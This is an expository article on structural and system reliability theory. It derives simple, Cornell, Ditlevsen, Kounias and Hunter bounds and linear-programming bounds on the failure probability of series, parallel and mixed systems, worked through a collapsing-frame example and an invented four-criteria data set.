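# System reliability bounds when failure is defined by many limit states

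## Failure defined by several limit states

System reliability theory is the part of reliability engineering that deals with objects that can fail in more than one way. A dike, for example, fails if the water rises above its crest, and also if its body gives way while the water is still low. The theory centers on the probability that some combination of such failures occurs, and the reliability of the system is one minus that probability. Engineers can rarely calculate this probability exactly, so since the 1960s structural engineers have calculated lower and upper bounds on it. The best known bounds require only the probabilities of single failures and of pairs of failures.

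The methods were developed for buildings and bridges, but Der Kiureghian's 2022 textbook, *Structural and System Reliability*, points out that they apply to any problem that can be stated as a set of pass-or-fail criteria with a logical rule for combining them. A classifier or controller that has learned its behaviour from data and must meet many safety criteria at once fits that description.

### A frame with three ways to collapse

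Straub and Der Kiureghian (2010), in *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods*, work with a small frame that has served as a test case since the 1980s. A vertical load v presses on its beam and a horizontal load h pushes it sideways. At five points along the frame the material can yield, after which that point turns like a hinge; r₁ to r₅ are the bending moments that the five points can resist before this happens. Once enough points have yielded, the frame becomes a mechanism and collapses. It can do so in three ways:

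- sideways sway: g₁ = r₁ + r₂ + r₄ + r₅ − 5h
- bending of the beam: g₂ = r₂ + 2r₃ + r₄ − 5v
- both movements combined: g₃ = r₁ + 2r₃ + 2r₄ + r₅ − 5h − 5v

Each g is a limit-state function, meaning a function of the uncertain inputs (here the strengths and loads) that is zero or negative exactly when the frame violates the corresponding criterion. Here, g is resistance minus demand. The boundary g = 0 is the limit state, and the set of inputs with g ≤ 0 is the failure event. The failure events for the three mechanisms are written F₁, F₂ and F₃.

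With all inputs at their average values (strengths of 150 kNm, a horizontal load of 50 kN and a vertical load of 60 kN), g₁, g₂ and g₃ are 350, 300 and 350, so the frame stands by a wide margin. If the strengths stay the same but the loads rise to h = 115 kN and v = 70 kN, g₁ = 25 and g₂ = 250 are still positive, but g₃ = −25. The frame collapses by the combined mechanism, although it would have passed a check for sway alone or for beam bending alone.

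The analyst chooses what counts as a separate criterion. According to the review *Structural System Reliability* (2021), the components of the analysis may be members of the structure, collapse mechanisms, moments in time, or kinds of internal force such as bending moment, shear and torsion. An engineer who also wants to account for shear in the beam adds a fourth function, g₄, and continues the analysis in the same way.

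Straub and Der Kiureghian let the strengths vary by 20 percent around their mean, the vertical load by 20 percent and the horizontal load by 40 percent, and calculate a probability of 0.026 that at least one mechanism forms in their model of the frame. Thoft-Christensen (2008) warns in *Papers* that calculated failure probabilities are much smaller than observed ones because the theory leaves out human error, which causes most structural failures.

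### Series, parallel and mixed systems

The frame is a series system: it fails when at least one of its failure events occurs. Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*, write the failure of a series system with m criteria as a union,

F = F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₘ, which is the same as min(g₁, …, gₘ) ≤ 0.

The minimum does the work because a single negative value is enough to pull it below zero. A parallel system fails only when all of its failure events occur together, so the union becomes an intersection and the minimum a maximum:

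F = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₘ, which is the same as max(g₁, …, gₘ) ≤ 0.

Jonkman, Steenbergen and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic Design*, give a simple bridge as an example of a series system, because it collapses if one girder fails. Their example of a parallel system is a foundation on many piles, because the other piles can take over the load of a pile that fails.

Most real systems mix the two. The general description uses cut sets, groups of failure events whose joint occurrence is enough to make the system fail. If c₁, c₂, …, c_K are the cut sets, the system fails when every event in at least one of them occurs:

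F = ⋃ₖ ⋂ᵢ Fᵢ, or equivalently minₖ maxᵢ gᵢ ≤ 0, where i runs over the members of cut set cₖ.

A series system is the special case in which every cut set has one member, and a parallel system is the case in which there is only one cut set, containing every component. A cut set is minimal if removing any member means it is no longer a cut set.

Finding the cut sets can be most of the work. Thoft-Christensen explains that in a structure without redundant members, the failure of any element causes the whole structure to fail, so listing the cut sets is trivial. In a redundant structure, the remaining elements take up the load, and collapse usually requires several failures. His procedure starts by assuming that one weak element has already failed. The analyst replaces that element with the load it can still carry if it is ductile, or with nothing if it is brittle, and recalculates the stresses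 in the remaining elements. Each element that is now close to failure forms a critical pair with the first. Another round gives critical triples, and he sees little to gain from going further.

Even when the cut sets are known, it is easy to omit a failure case when making them mutually exclusive so that their probabilities add. Haukaas (2024), in *System Reliability*, considers a system of four components with the cut sets {3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}. Adding the condition "component 1 holds" to the first group makes the two groups mutually exclusive. However, the system also fails when components 1, 3 and 4 fail while 2 holds, and neither group now includes that case.

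### Four criteria in a million runs

A small invented data set will serve for all the calculations that follow. Someone runs a system one million times and checks each run against four criteria, A, B, C and D. In 999,320 runs the system meets all four. The remaining runs divide by the exact combination of criteria that they violate:

| Criteria violated, and no others | Runs | Any violation | A, or both B and C | All four |
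|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 150 | 150 | – |
| B | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| C | 80 | 80 | – | – |
| D | 40 | 40 | – | – |
| A, B | 120 | 120 | 120 | – |
| A, C | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| B, C | 30 | 30 | 30 | – |
| C, D | 30 | 30 | – | – |
| A, B, C | 60 | 60 | 60 | – |
| A, B, C, D | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 680 | 680 | 430 | 20 |

The last three columns show three systems built on the same four criteria. If any violation counts as failure, the system is a series system and fails in 680 runs. If failure requires violating all four criteria, it is a parallel system and fails in 20. The middle column shows a mixed system with the cut sets {A} and {B, C}. Its failure condition is min(g_A, max(g_B, g_C)) ≤ 0, and it fails in 430 runs, of which 400 violate A and the other 30 violate B and C but not A.

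Adding up the rows that contain a given letter gives that event's single failure probability, which is its probability whether or not the other events occur. Per million runs, these are 400 for A, 330 for B, 270 for C and 90 for D. Adding up the rows that contain two given letters gives the pair probabilities: 200 for A and B, 130 for A and C, 110 for B and C, 50 for C and D, and 20 each for A with D and B with D. For now, we treat these counts as exact probabilities, so that P(A) = 0.0004, and ignore sampling error.

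### What the single probabilities leave out

Analysts hardly ever have the full table. They usually have only the four single probabilities, because they can study each criterion separately. These probabilities add up to 1,090 per million, while the series system fails in 680 runs per million. The sum is too large because it counts a run once for each criterion the run violates.

The inclusion-exclusion formula repairs this exactly. One adds the single probabilities, subtracts the pairs, adds the triples, subtracts the quadruples, and so on through all the events. The pairs here sum to 530. The triples sum to 140: 80 for A, B and C, and 20 for each of the three triples that include D. The one quadruple is 20. So

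1,090 − 530 + 140 − 20 = 680.

Stopping after the pairs would have given 560, which is too low. The formula must include every overlap, so it has 2ᵐ − 1 terms for m criteria, which is 15 terms for four criteria and more than a million for twenty.

Without the overlaps, the single probabilities only loosely constrain the failure probability of a series system. If the 330 runs that violate B, the 270 that violate C and the 90 that violate D were all among the 400 that violate A, the system would fail in 400 runs. If no run violated more than one criterion, the single probabilities would be the same, but the system would fail in 1,090 runs.

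The usual way to handle this is to assume independence, but that assumption is poor for rare events. If violations of A and B were independent, they would coincide in 0.0004 × 0.00033 of all runs, or about 0.13 runs per million, whereas the data set has 200. Failure events that occur together more often than independence implies are positively dependent. For a series system, the error is on the safe side, since independence gives almost the full 1,090 instead of 680. For a parallel system, the error is large and unsafe. Multiplying the four single probabilities gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the violation of all four criteria, while the true figure is 2 × 10⁻⁵, more than six billion times as large.

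Positive dependence commonly arises because several criteria share an input. Jonkman and colleagues work through a series system of two elements under one load. Each element has a strength with mean 10 kN and standard deviation 1 kN, independent of the other's, and the load has mean 4 kN and standard deviation 1 kN. The safety margin of each element is its strength minus the load, and the shared load gives the two margins a correlation of 0.5. Lowering the standard deviation of each strength to 0.45 kN and raising that of the load to 1.34 kN keeps the variance of each margin at 2 and leaves each element's failure probability unchanged, but it raises the correlation to 0.9. An analyst therefore cannot distinguish the two designs from the failure probabilities of the individual elements alone.

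How much correlation matters depends on the kind of system. Jonkman and colleagues conclude from their example that correlation has to be very high to change the failure probability of a series system much. According to Haukaas, the joint failure of two elements becomes significant at a correlation of roughly 0.5. The failure probability of a parallel system is the probability that all its elements fail together, so even a modest correlation deserves attention there.

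### Standard normal space and the reliability index

Uncertain inputs, such as loads in kilonewtons and strengths in kilonewton-metres, have different units and differently shaped distributions. Engineers therefore convert them to standard normal space, where they become independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. For an independent input x with cumulative distribution function F, the conversion is u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The conversion preserves percentiles, so a load that only 0.135 percent of loads exceed becomes u = 3. In *Non-Normal Dependent Vectors in Structural Safety*, Hohenbichler and Rackwitz (1981) worked out a conversion for dependent inputs, which requires their joint distribution or a suitable set of conditional distributions.

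In the new coordinates, the probability density depends only on the distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows. The most probable point of a failure event is therefore the one nearest the origin, which engineers call the design point. Its distance from the origin is the reliability index, β. If the limit state is flat, the failure probability is exactly Φ(−β), however many inputs there are; for β = 3 it is 0.00135. If the limit state is curved, the first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces it with its tangent plane at the design point, so Φ(−β) is an approximation.

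For example, one of the two elements above, with its original spreads, has a strength of 10 + u₁ and a load of 4 + u₂, so g = 6 + u₁ − u₂ and the limit state is a straight line. The point on that line nearest the origin is u₁ = −3, u₂ = 3, where the strength and load are both 7 kN. Its distance from the origin is √18, so β is about 4.24 and the failure probability is about 0.000011. (Jonkman and colleagues print 4.29 because they round the square root of 2 to 1.4.) A whole system's failure probability can also be converted to a reliability index, and the frame's probability of 0.026 corresponds to an index of 1.94.

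### Why engineers turned to bounds

The failure probability of a system is the integral of the probability density over all inputs that make it fail. Papaioannou and Straub note that the region of failure often consists of separate pieces with kinks where two limit states meet. The analyst knows this region only point by point, and each point requires a run of an engineering model that may be slow. Plain simulation doesn't require knowing the region's shape, but at a failure probability of 0.00001 a million runs yield only about ten failures. Replacing every limit state with a flat surface still leaves a multivariate normal integral with one dimension for each failure event. Haukaas shows that for two events this reduces to an ordinary integral over a single variable. For more than two, the integral is hard to evaluate unless the events are uncorrelated.

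In *Bounds on the Reliability of Structural Systems* (1967), C. Allin Cornell explained that a structure has many mutually dependent ways to fail, and that finding its exact reliability would be "extremely difficult even if the necessary joint distribution functions were known". Bounds were relatively easy to obtain, and his used only single failure probabilities. He also suspected that in many civil engineering cases the failure events are closer to perfect dependence than to the independence that engineers often assumed. This is hard to reconcile with the two-element example, where a correlation of 0.5 changes little. *Structural System Reliability* traces the later use of pair probabilities from Kounias in 1968 and Hunter in 1976 to Ove Ditlevsen, whose lower and upper bounds of 1979 became the standard tool. Meanwhile, in 1974, Hasofer and Lind had redefined the reliability index so that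 it no longer depended on how the limit-state function was written. In the early 1980s Hohenbichler and Rackwitz in Munich extended the first-order approximation from single criteria to systems, which gave engineers a practical way to calculate the pair probabilities that Ditlevsen's bounds require.

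## Simple and Ditlevsen bounds on the probability of any failure

Suppose an analyst knows only the single failure probabilities p₁, …, pₘ of a series system. The system fails whenever F₁ occurs, so its failure probability P(F) is at least p₁. The same goes for every other failure event, which means P(F) is at least as large as the largest single probability. The sum of the single probabilities counts every failing outcome at least once, so it can be too large but never too small:

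max pᵢ ≤ P(F) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ.

The upper limit is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. Both the lower and upper limits hold however the failure events depend on each other. For the invented data set, the limits are 400 and 1,090 per million, and the true probability of any failure is 680 per million.

Narrowing this interval requires more information about the events. Platz (1982), in *Bounds for the probability of a union*, a survey for a Nordic reactor safety project, credits the proof to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017), in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability Using Partial Information*, explain that one can prove a bound is the best possible by constructing events that have the given probabilities and reach it. In the two extreme cases described earlier, the four criteria reach the lower limit because A's 400 runs include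 all the other violations, and the upper limit because no violations overlap. If the sum of the probabilities exceeds 1, the upper limit is 1. An analyst who knows only the total of 1,090 and the number of criteria has to use the average, 272.5, as the lower limit. Four events that always occur together, each with probability 272.5 per million, would reach it.

The interval widens with the number of criteria. With twenty equally probable failure events, the upper limit is twenty times the lower one.

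### Cornell's upper limit and its condition

Cornell's upper limit of 1967 is slightly lower than the union bound. If the failure events were independent, the probability that none of them occurs would be the product of the factors 1 − pᵢ. Zhao, Zhong and Ang (2007), in *Estimating Joint Failure Probability of Series Structural Systems*, state his bounds as

max pᵢ ≤ P(F) ≤ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ).

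They state the upper limit without a condition, but it holds if and only if the probability of meeting all the criteria is at least the product of the factors 1 − pᵢ. For two events with pair probability p₁₂, this means p₁₂ ≥ p₁p₂, so the events must occur together at least as often as they would if they were independent.

Two mutually exclusive events violate the condition. For example, a tank fails if its pressure rises above 10 bar or drops below 2 bar, each with probability 0.1. The pressure can't be too high and too low at the same time, so the tank fails with probability 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Cornell's formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, which is less than the actual probability.

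With more than two events, checking the pairs is not enough. Two fair coin tosses give a counterexample with three events: the first coin shows heads, the second coin shows heads, and both coins show the same face. Each has probability 0.5, and any two are independent, so every pair passes the test with equality. But at least one of the three always occurs, because if neither coin shows heads, both show tails and therefore the same face. The probability of the union is 1, whereas the formula gives 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

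Association, a stronger form of positive dependence that Platz takes from work by Esary and Proschan in 1970, does guarantee the limit. Events are associated if any two quantities that never fall as more of the events occur never have a negative correlation. An analyst can often establish this without calculation, because it's enough that the inputs are independent and that each input moves all the limit-state functions it affects in the same direction. The frame with three collapse mechanisms passes this test because extra strength at any of the five points never lowers g₁, g₂ or g₃, and extra load never raises them. The tank fails it because higher pressure brings one limit state closer and moves the other further away. Failure events are also associated if the safety margins are jointly normal and no two of them have a negative correlation.

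For rare failures, Cornell's formula barely improves on the union bound. In the invented data set, it gives 1,089.6 per million instead of 1,090. The improvement is never more than half the square of the sum of the single probabilities, which here is 0.6 per million. An analyst who is unsure how the failures depend on each other can use the union bound and get a result almost as tight. The formula matters more when the single probabilities are large. For ten independent events with probability 0.2 each, the formula gives 0.89, while the sum is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

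### Adding the pair probabilities

A real improvement requires information about how much the events overlap, and pair probabilities are the simplest information of this kind. Number the failure events in any order and add them to the union one at a time. Each new event contributes only the outcomes that the earlier events do not already include. Therefore

P(F) = p₁ + Σᵢ P(Fᵢ occurs and none of F₁, …, Fᵢ₋₁ does), with i running from 2 to m.

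The calculation so far is exact. With the criteria in the order A, B, C, D, the invented data set has 400 runs that violate A, 130 that violate B but not A, 110 that violate C but neither A nor B, and 40 that violate only D, for a total of 680.

The contribution of Fᵢ equals pᵢ minus the probability of the part of Fᵢ that earlier events already cover. This covered part is itself a union. Its members are the overlaps of Fᵢ with F₁, with F₂ and so on up to Fᵢ₋₁, and the probabilities of these overlaps are the pair probabilities pᵢⱼ. The simple bounds from the start of this section apply to this smaller union:

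- The covered part has at most the probability Σⱼ pᵢⱼ, so Fᵢ contributes at least pᵢ − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ. A contribution can't be negative, so if this difference drops below zero, zero takes its place.
- The covered part has at least the probability of the largest overlap, so Fᵢ contributes at most pᵢ − maxⱼ pᵢⱼ.

Adding up the contributions gives the Ditlevsen bounds:

P(F) ≥ p₁ + Σᵢ max(0, pᵢ − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ)

P(F) ≤ p₁ + Σᵢ (pᵢ − maxⱼ pᵢⱼ)

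Here i runs from 2 to m, and j runs over the events numbered before i. The upper bound equals the sum of the single probabilities minus one pair probability for each event after the first. For two events, both bounds reduce to p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂, which is exact.

In the data set, the order A, B, C, D gives the following contributions, in runs per million:

| Criterion added | At least | True contribution | At most |
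|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| B | 330 − 200 = 130 | 130 | 330 − 200 = 130 |
| C | 270 − 130 − 110 = 30 | 110 | 270 − 130 = 140 |
| D | 90 − 20 − 20 − 50 = 0 | 40 | 90 − 50 = 40 |
| Total | 560 | 680 | 710 |

The interval has shrunk from 690 to 150 per million, and most of the remaining width comes from C. Of the 270 runs that violate C, 130 also violate A and 110 also violate B, but the pair probabilities do not determine how many runs are in both groups. If the groups shared no runs, 240 of the 270 would also violate A or B. If the smaller group lay inside the larger one, only 130 would. The actual number is 160.

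Ditlevsen's *Narrow Reliability Bounds for Structural Systems* (1979) brought the bounds into structural engineering, although Platz also credits the upper one to Erik Vanmarcke, who worked on structural reliability earlier in the 1970s. In *Structural Reliability Methods* (2005), Ditlevsen and Madsen prove both bounds slightly differently. They assign each failure event a variable that is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, show that the inequalities hold for these variables in every outcome, and then take averages, since the average of each variable is the probability of its event. The proof doesn't use normal distributions, flat limit states or even limit-state functions, so the bounds apply to any events whose single and pair probabilities an analyst knows, including counts of runs.

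### Subtracting every pair

Stopping the inclusion-exclusion formula after subtracting the pairs gives a lower bound on the failure probability, not an estimate of it. The bound is named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni and is 560 for the data set.

Subtracting the pairs from the sum does not count every failed run exactly once. A run that violates k criteria appears k times in the sum and k(k − 1)/2 times among the pairs. The difference is 1 for a run that violates one or two criteria, 0 for three, −2 for four and −5 for five. In the data set, 600 runs count as 1, 60 count as 0, and 20 count as −2, which makes 560. With two events, the difference is exact. With three or more, it equals the true probability if no outcome violates more than two criteria and is too low otherwise, so it is not a safe upper limit. Treating it as one here would miss 120 of the 680 failures.

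The lower bound can even be negative, which makes it useless. If four events always occur together with probability p, it gives 4p − 6p = −2p. Platz gives a less extreme example of ten events with probabilities from 0.03 to 0.30, which sum to 1.41. Subtracting the joint probabilities of all 45 pairs leaves a lower bound of 0.068, which is weaker than the 0.30 given by the most likely event alone.

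Yang and colleagues describe a repair by Dawson and Sankoff from 1967, which also needs only two totals, the sum S₁ of the single probabilities and the sum S₂ of the pair probabilities. Let k be 1 plus the whole-number part of 2S₂/S₁. Then the failure probability is at least

2S₁/(k + 1) − 2S₂/(k(k + 1)),

and no better lower bound follows from the two totals alone. For Platz's ten events k is 2, and the bound rises from 0.068 to 0.493. For the four criteria k is 1, the formula reduces to S₁ − S₂, and the bound remains 560. Any improvement on 560 has to use the individual pair probabilities.

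Ditlevsen's lower bound drops an event's contribution if it would be negative. One can also leave events out from the start. The union of all the events is at least as probable as the union of any subset, so Bonferroni's lower bound for a subset is also a lower bound for the system. In 1968 Kounias proposed using the subset that gives the highest bound. For the four criteria this is A, B and D, which gives 820 − 240 = 580 runs. Including C would add 270 runs but subtract 290 for its overlaps. For Platz's events, a subset of four gives a bound of 0.578.

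### Trees and the order of the events

Ditlevsen's bounds depend on how the analyst numbers the events. The order A, B, C, D gave 560 to 710. Moving C to the end (A, B, D, C) raises the lower bound to 400 + 130 + 50 + 0 = 580, because the overlaps of C with the other three events now exceed its own probability and its contribution is set at zero instead of −20. The move also loosens the upper bound to 740, because D now comes before C and the overlap subtracted for D is only 20, with A or B, instead of 50. The order D, B, A, C also gives an upper bound of 740, and D, B, C, A gives 760.

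Every order gives valid bounds, so an analyst can take the lower bound from one order and the upper bound from another. For the four criteria, no single order gives both the best lower bound and the best upper bound. Of the 24 possible orders, the six with C last give the best lower bound, 580, but an upper bound of 740. Eight others give the best upper bound, 710, but a lower bound of 560. Combining the best bounds gives a range of 580 to 710.

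Trying every order soon becomes impractical, since ten events have more than 3.6 million orders, but the upper bound doesn't require it. Ditlevsen's formula subtracts, for each event after the first, one overlap with an earlier event. Kounias's upper bound, also from 1968, subtracts the overlaps of all the other events with one central event. The best center here is A, whose overlaps of 200, 130 and 20 bring the sum down to 740. Hunter (1976), in *An upper bound for the probability of a union*, derived a larger family of upper bounds that includes Kounias's, and Platz shows that it also includes Ditlevsen's. In a graph with the events as points and each subtracted overlap as a link between two points, the subtraction gives an upper bound if the links form a spanning tree, which means that they connect all the points without closing a loop.

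To see why, suppose an outcome violates k criteria. The sum of the single probabilities counts it k times. A tree can have at most k − 1 links among these k events, since one more link would close a loop. The subtraction therefore removes at most k − 1 counts, and the outcome still counts at least once. With three events, subtracting all three pairwise overlaps closes a loop, so an outcome that violates all three criteria counts 3 − 3 = 0 times. Subtracting every pair therefore fails as an upper bound.

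The best upper bound of this kind comes from the tree whose overlaps have the largest sum. Four events have 16 spanning trees and ten have 100 million, but a short procedure that Platz describes finds the best one. The tree starts as any single event. Each step finds the event outside the tree that has the largest overlap with an event inside it and links the two, until the tree contains every event. Starting from A, the procedure links B to A (200), then C to A (130), then D to C (50). These overlaps sum to 380, so the bound is 1,090 − 380 = 710.

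Taking the largest available link at each step always finds an optimal spanning tree, although Yang and colleagues call the result of such a stepwise search sub-optimal. The same procedure gives the best order for Ditlevsen's upper bound. If the analyst numbers the events in the order they join the tree, Ditlevsen's formula subtracts each new event's link to the tree and so gives Hunter's bound. No other order gives a tighter bound, because the links subtracted under any order form a spanning tree.

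The lower bound is harder to optimize. The highest value of Ditlevsen's lower bound over all orders equals the highest value of Kounias's bound over all subsets. If the events of a subset are numbered first, Ditlevsen's bound is at least as high as Kounias's bound for that subset. Conversely, the events that make positive contributions in any order form a subset for which Kounias's bound is at least as high as Ditlevsen's. But m events have 2ᵐ subsets, and no procedure as short as the one for trees finds the best one. Yang and colleagues mention a stepwise search that finds a good subset, but not necessarily the best. *The influence of failure mode order on structural system reliability* (1990) proposes an optimality criterion for the lower bound and a tree search for the upper one. Song and Der Kiureghian (2003), in *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming*, calculate bounds that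 do not depend on the order.

The bounds compare as follows for the four criteria and for Platz's ten events, with Ditlevsen's bounds calculated in the order in which the events are listed:

| Bound | Four criteria, per million | Platz's ten events |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single probability (lower) | 400 | 0.300 |
| Sum minus all pairs (lower) | 560 | 0.068 |
| Ditlevsen (lower) | 560 | 0.539 |
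| Kounias, best subset (lower) | 580 | 0.578 |
| Hunter, best tree (upper) | 710 | 0.918 |
| Ditlevsen (upper) | 710 | 0.969 |
| Kounias, best center (upper) | 740 | 0.948 |
| Union bound (upper) | 1,090 | 1 |

Kounias's upper bound is tighter than Ditlevsen's for the ten events but looser for the four criteria. Hunter's is never looser than either. For the ten events, the gap between the lower and upper bounds is wide even with the best subset and the best tree, because the events are frequent and overlap heavily. Overlaps among three or more events make up much of the total, and the pair probabilities do not determine them.

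### Width of the bounds in structural examples

Structural failure events are usually much rarer than Platz's ten events, and the bounds on the probability of any failure can be very close together. Zhao and colleagues analyze a cable-supported beam that can fail in four ways. Two of these account for nearly all the failures and rarely occur together. Ditlevsen's bounds are 577.9 and 579.0 per million, and direct integration gives 578.0.

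The gap between the bounds depends mainly on the correlation between the safety margins. Ditlevsen and Madsen study a steel truss with 13 bars that fails if any bar yields. The loads are fixed, the bar strengths are random and equally correlated, and each bar has a reliability index of 4.57. If the strengths are uncorrelated, the reliability index of the whole truss is 4. At a correlation of 0.5, simple formulas that determine each pair probability only to within a factor of two still put the failure probability of the truss between 12.35 and 12.95 times that of a single bar. The union bound is the sum of the single-bar probabilities, or 13 times that of one bar, so it is almost exact.

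At a correlation of 0.9, the same formulas give lower and upper bounds of 2.2 and 11.2 times the failure probability of a single bar. The lower bound then includes contributions from only four bars, because for each of the other nine, the possible overlaps with earlier bars add up to more than the bar's own failure probability. The corresponding reliability indices are about 4.40 and 4.03, which shows that a modest gap between two indices can represent a factor of five in probability.

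Ditlevsen and Madsen also return to a frame with three collapse mechanisms, this time with fixed loads and independently varying strengths. The correlations between the three safety margins are 0.41, 0.63 and 0.77. If each mechanism has a reliability index of 4, the bounds place the frame's index between 3.74 and 3.76, and assuming independence gives 3.73. They conclude that correlation between the margins hardly matters for the frame, but add that this does not extend to correlation between the inputs. If the five strengths vary together, the spread of each safety margin changes, which changes the failure probabilities of the individual mechanisms used in every bound.

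Errors in the single probabilities are a more serious problem than the width of the interval. Zhao and colleagues analyze a different frame with six collapse mechanisms and calculate the reliability index of each by the first-order method. Ditlevsen's lower bound is then 702 per million, but a simulation with ten million samples gives 615, with a standard error of about 8. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. The first-order method had underestimated the reliability indices and so overestimated the single failure probabilities. With more accurate indices, the bounds become 584 and 715, and the simulated value falls between them. The inequalities are exact, but any error in the single and pair probabilities carries through to the bounds.

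The corrected figures also show how much the order of the events can matter in a real calculation. Zhao and colleagues order the mechanisms by decreasing failure probability, as engineers often do. Using the best spanning tree instead lowers the upper bound from 715 to 704. Leaving out the third and fifth mechanisms, which overlap strongly with the others, raises the lower bound from 584 to 621. Together, these changes narrow the interval by more than a third without any new information. The improved lower bound is above the simulated 615, but by less than one standard error, so the two are compatible.

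### Parallel and mixed systems

In a parallel system, every added failure event can only lower the failure probability. The bounds follow from those for a series system by turning the question around. All the criteria are violated unless at least one of them holds, and "at least one of them holds" is a union. Criterion i holds with probability 1 − pᵢ. The simple bounds on this union lead to the Fréchet bounds:

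max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(F₁ ∩ … ∩ Fₘ) ≤ min pᵢ.

The lower bound is useful only for frequent events. If two events have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, they must occur together with a probability of at least 0.5, because their probabilities add up to 1.5, which exceeds 1 by 0.5. The probabilities of two rare events add up to less than 1, so the lower bound is zero. For the four criteria, the Fréchet bounds are 0 and 90 per million, and the true value is 20 per million.

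Pair probabilities lower the upper bound on the probability that every criterion is violated. An outcome that violates every criterion also violates any two of them, so the smallest pair probability is an upper bound. In the data set, A and D are violated together in 20 runs per million. This is the exact probability of violating all four criteria, because every run that violates both A and D also violates B and C. Usually some runs would violate the pair but not all the other criteria, and the bound would be too high.

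Ditlevsen's more elaborate formula rarely does better here. *Second‐Order Upper Bounds on Probability of Intersection of Failure Events* (1994) examines the upper bound obtained by applying his lower bound to the union of the events "criterion i holds". Each of these events has a probability close to 1. A third event's overlaps with the first two therefore add up to nearly 2, far more than its own probability, and its contribution becomes zero. Only the first two events contribute, and the bound is the probability that both of those criteria fail. According to the note, in practical problems this is the joint probability of the two least probable failure events. In the data set those are C and D, whose pair probability is 50, so using them would miss the better bound of 20. Checking all the pairs is easy and avoids this.

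Pair probabilities rarely give a lower bound above zero on the probability that all three criteria are violated. The runs that violate A and B and the runs that violate A and C all lie among the runs that violate A. If the two groups together have more runs than A, some runs must belong to both and so violate all three criteria. Here the groups have 200 and 130 runs, and 400 runs violate A, so the groups need not overlap. Starting from B or C also gives a lower bound of zero, although 80 runs violate all three criteria.

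Analysts often skip the bounds and multiply the individual probabilities. Du (2015), in *System Reliability Analysis with Dependent Component Failures during Early Design Stage*, explains that analysts usually lack the information to do anything else early in a design, and warns that the errors may be large. The product is exact if the events are independent. If they are associated, Platz shows that it is a lower bound on the probability that all of them occur. For the four criteria, the product was billions of times too small. An engineer who multiplies the failure probabilities of redundant parts therefore gets the lowest joint failure probability that association allows.

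Mixed systems require both kinds of calculation, because a mixed system is a series system whose members are its cut sets, and each cut set is a small parallel system. The overlap of two cut sets can involve more than two failure events, so pair probabilities may not be enough to calculate it. In the data set, for example, the cut set {A} fails in 400 runs and {B, C} fails in 110. The system fails in 510 runs minus the number in which both cut sets fail, which are the runs that violate A, B and C. The pair probabilities show only that this overlap is between 0 and 110 runs, which leaves a failure probability between 400 and 510 per million. The actual overlap is 80 runs, which gives the exact value of 430 per million. Song and Der Kiureghian note that no general formula for bounds exists for mixed systems, although linear programming can handle them.

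The overlap probabilities are easy to calculate if the basic components fail independently. Platz analyzes a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system's failure back to failures of its components, with ten minimal cut sets of two to four components each, where every component fails independently with probability 0.1. Two cut sets overlap when all the components in either of them fail, so the probability of the overlap is 0.1 raised to the number of those components. The exact probability of system failure is 0.0580. The union bound is 0.0631, Cornell's formula gives 0.0614, Kounias's upper bound is 0.0607, and Ditlevsen's and Hunter's are both 0.0605. Bonferroni's lower bound is 0.0575. Cornell's formula is valid here even though some cut sets share components, because another component failure never makes a cut set less likely to fail. If the components were dependent, Platz would have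 needed a separate joint probability for every overlap, some involving six or more components.

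## The sharpest bounds, by linear programming

The formulas above cover series and parallel systems, and each uses the pair probabilities in one fixed way. Another approach is to calculate the lowest and highest failure probability that the known probabilities allow. George Boole posed this problem in 1854. In 1965 the logician Theodore Hailperin stated it as a linear program, which minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Song and Der Kiureghian brought the method into structural engineering in 2003 with *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming*. The method works for any combination of failure events.

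### Cells as unknowns

A set of k events divides the possible outcomes into 2ᵏ cells, one for each combination of events that occur and events that don't. Four criteria give 16 cells, and the invented data set has runs in 11 of them, including the cell for runs that meet every criterion.

An analyst who doesn't have the full table treats the 16 cell probabilities as unknowns that can't be negative and must add up to 1. Each known probability adds one equation. The failure probability of A is the sum of the eight cells in which A occurs, a pair probability is the sum of four cells, and a triple probability is the sum of two.

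The failure probability of the system is also a sum of cells. For a series system, it includes every cell except the one in which no event occurs. For the mixed system with the cut sets {A} and {B, C}, it includes the eight cells with A and the two cells with B and C but not A. Song and Der Kiureghian (2004), in *Reliability of Electrical Substation Equipment Connected by Rigid Bus*, write the program as

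minimize (or maximize) cᵀp, subject to a₁p = b₁ and a₂p ≥ b₂,

where p lists the cell probabilities, c has a 1 for each cell in which the system fails and a 0 for the others, and the two conditions hold the known values and the known limits. Solving the program once for the minimum and once for the maximum gives the two bounds.

### The four criteria again

With four single and six pair probabilities, plus the condition that all cells add up to 1, there are 11 equations for 16 unknowns. Five quantities remain free: the four triple probabilities and the probability of violating all four criteria. Write ABC for the number of runs per million that violate A, B and C, whatever happens to D, and likewise for the others. The inclusion-exclusion formula then gives

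P(F) = 560 + ABC + ABD + ACD + BCD − ABCD.

The lower bound comes from the cell for runs that violate only C, which can't be negative:

270 − 130 − 110 − 50 + ABC + ACD + BCD − ABCD ≥ 0.

So ABC + ACD + BCD − ABCD is at least 20. ABD is at least zero, which means P(F) is at least 580.

The upper bound comes from two other cells. The cell for B and C alone requires ABC + BCD − ABCD ≤ 110, and the cell for A and D alone requires ABD + ACD − ABCD ≤ 20. Adding these gives P(F) ≤ 560 + 110 + 20 + ABCD. Since A and D occur together in only 20 runs, ABCD is at most 20, so P(F) is at most 710.

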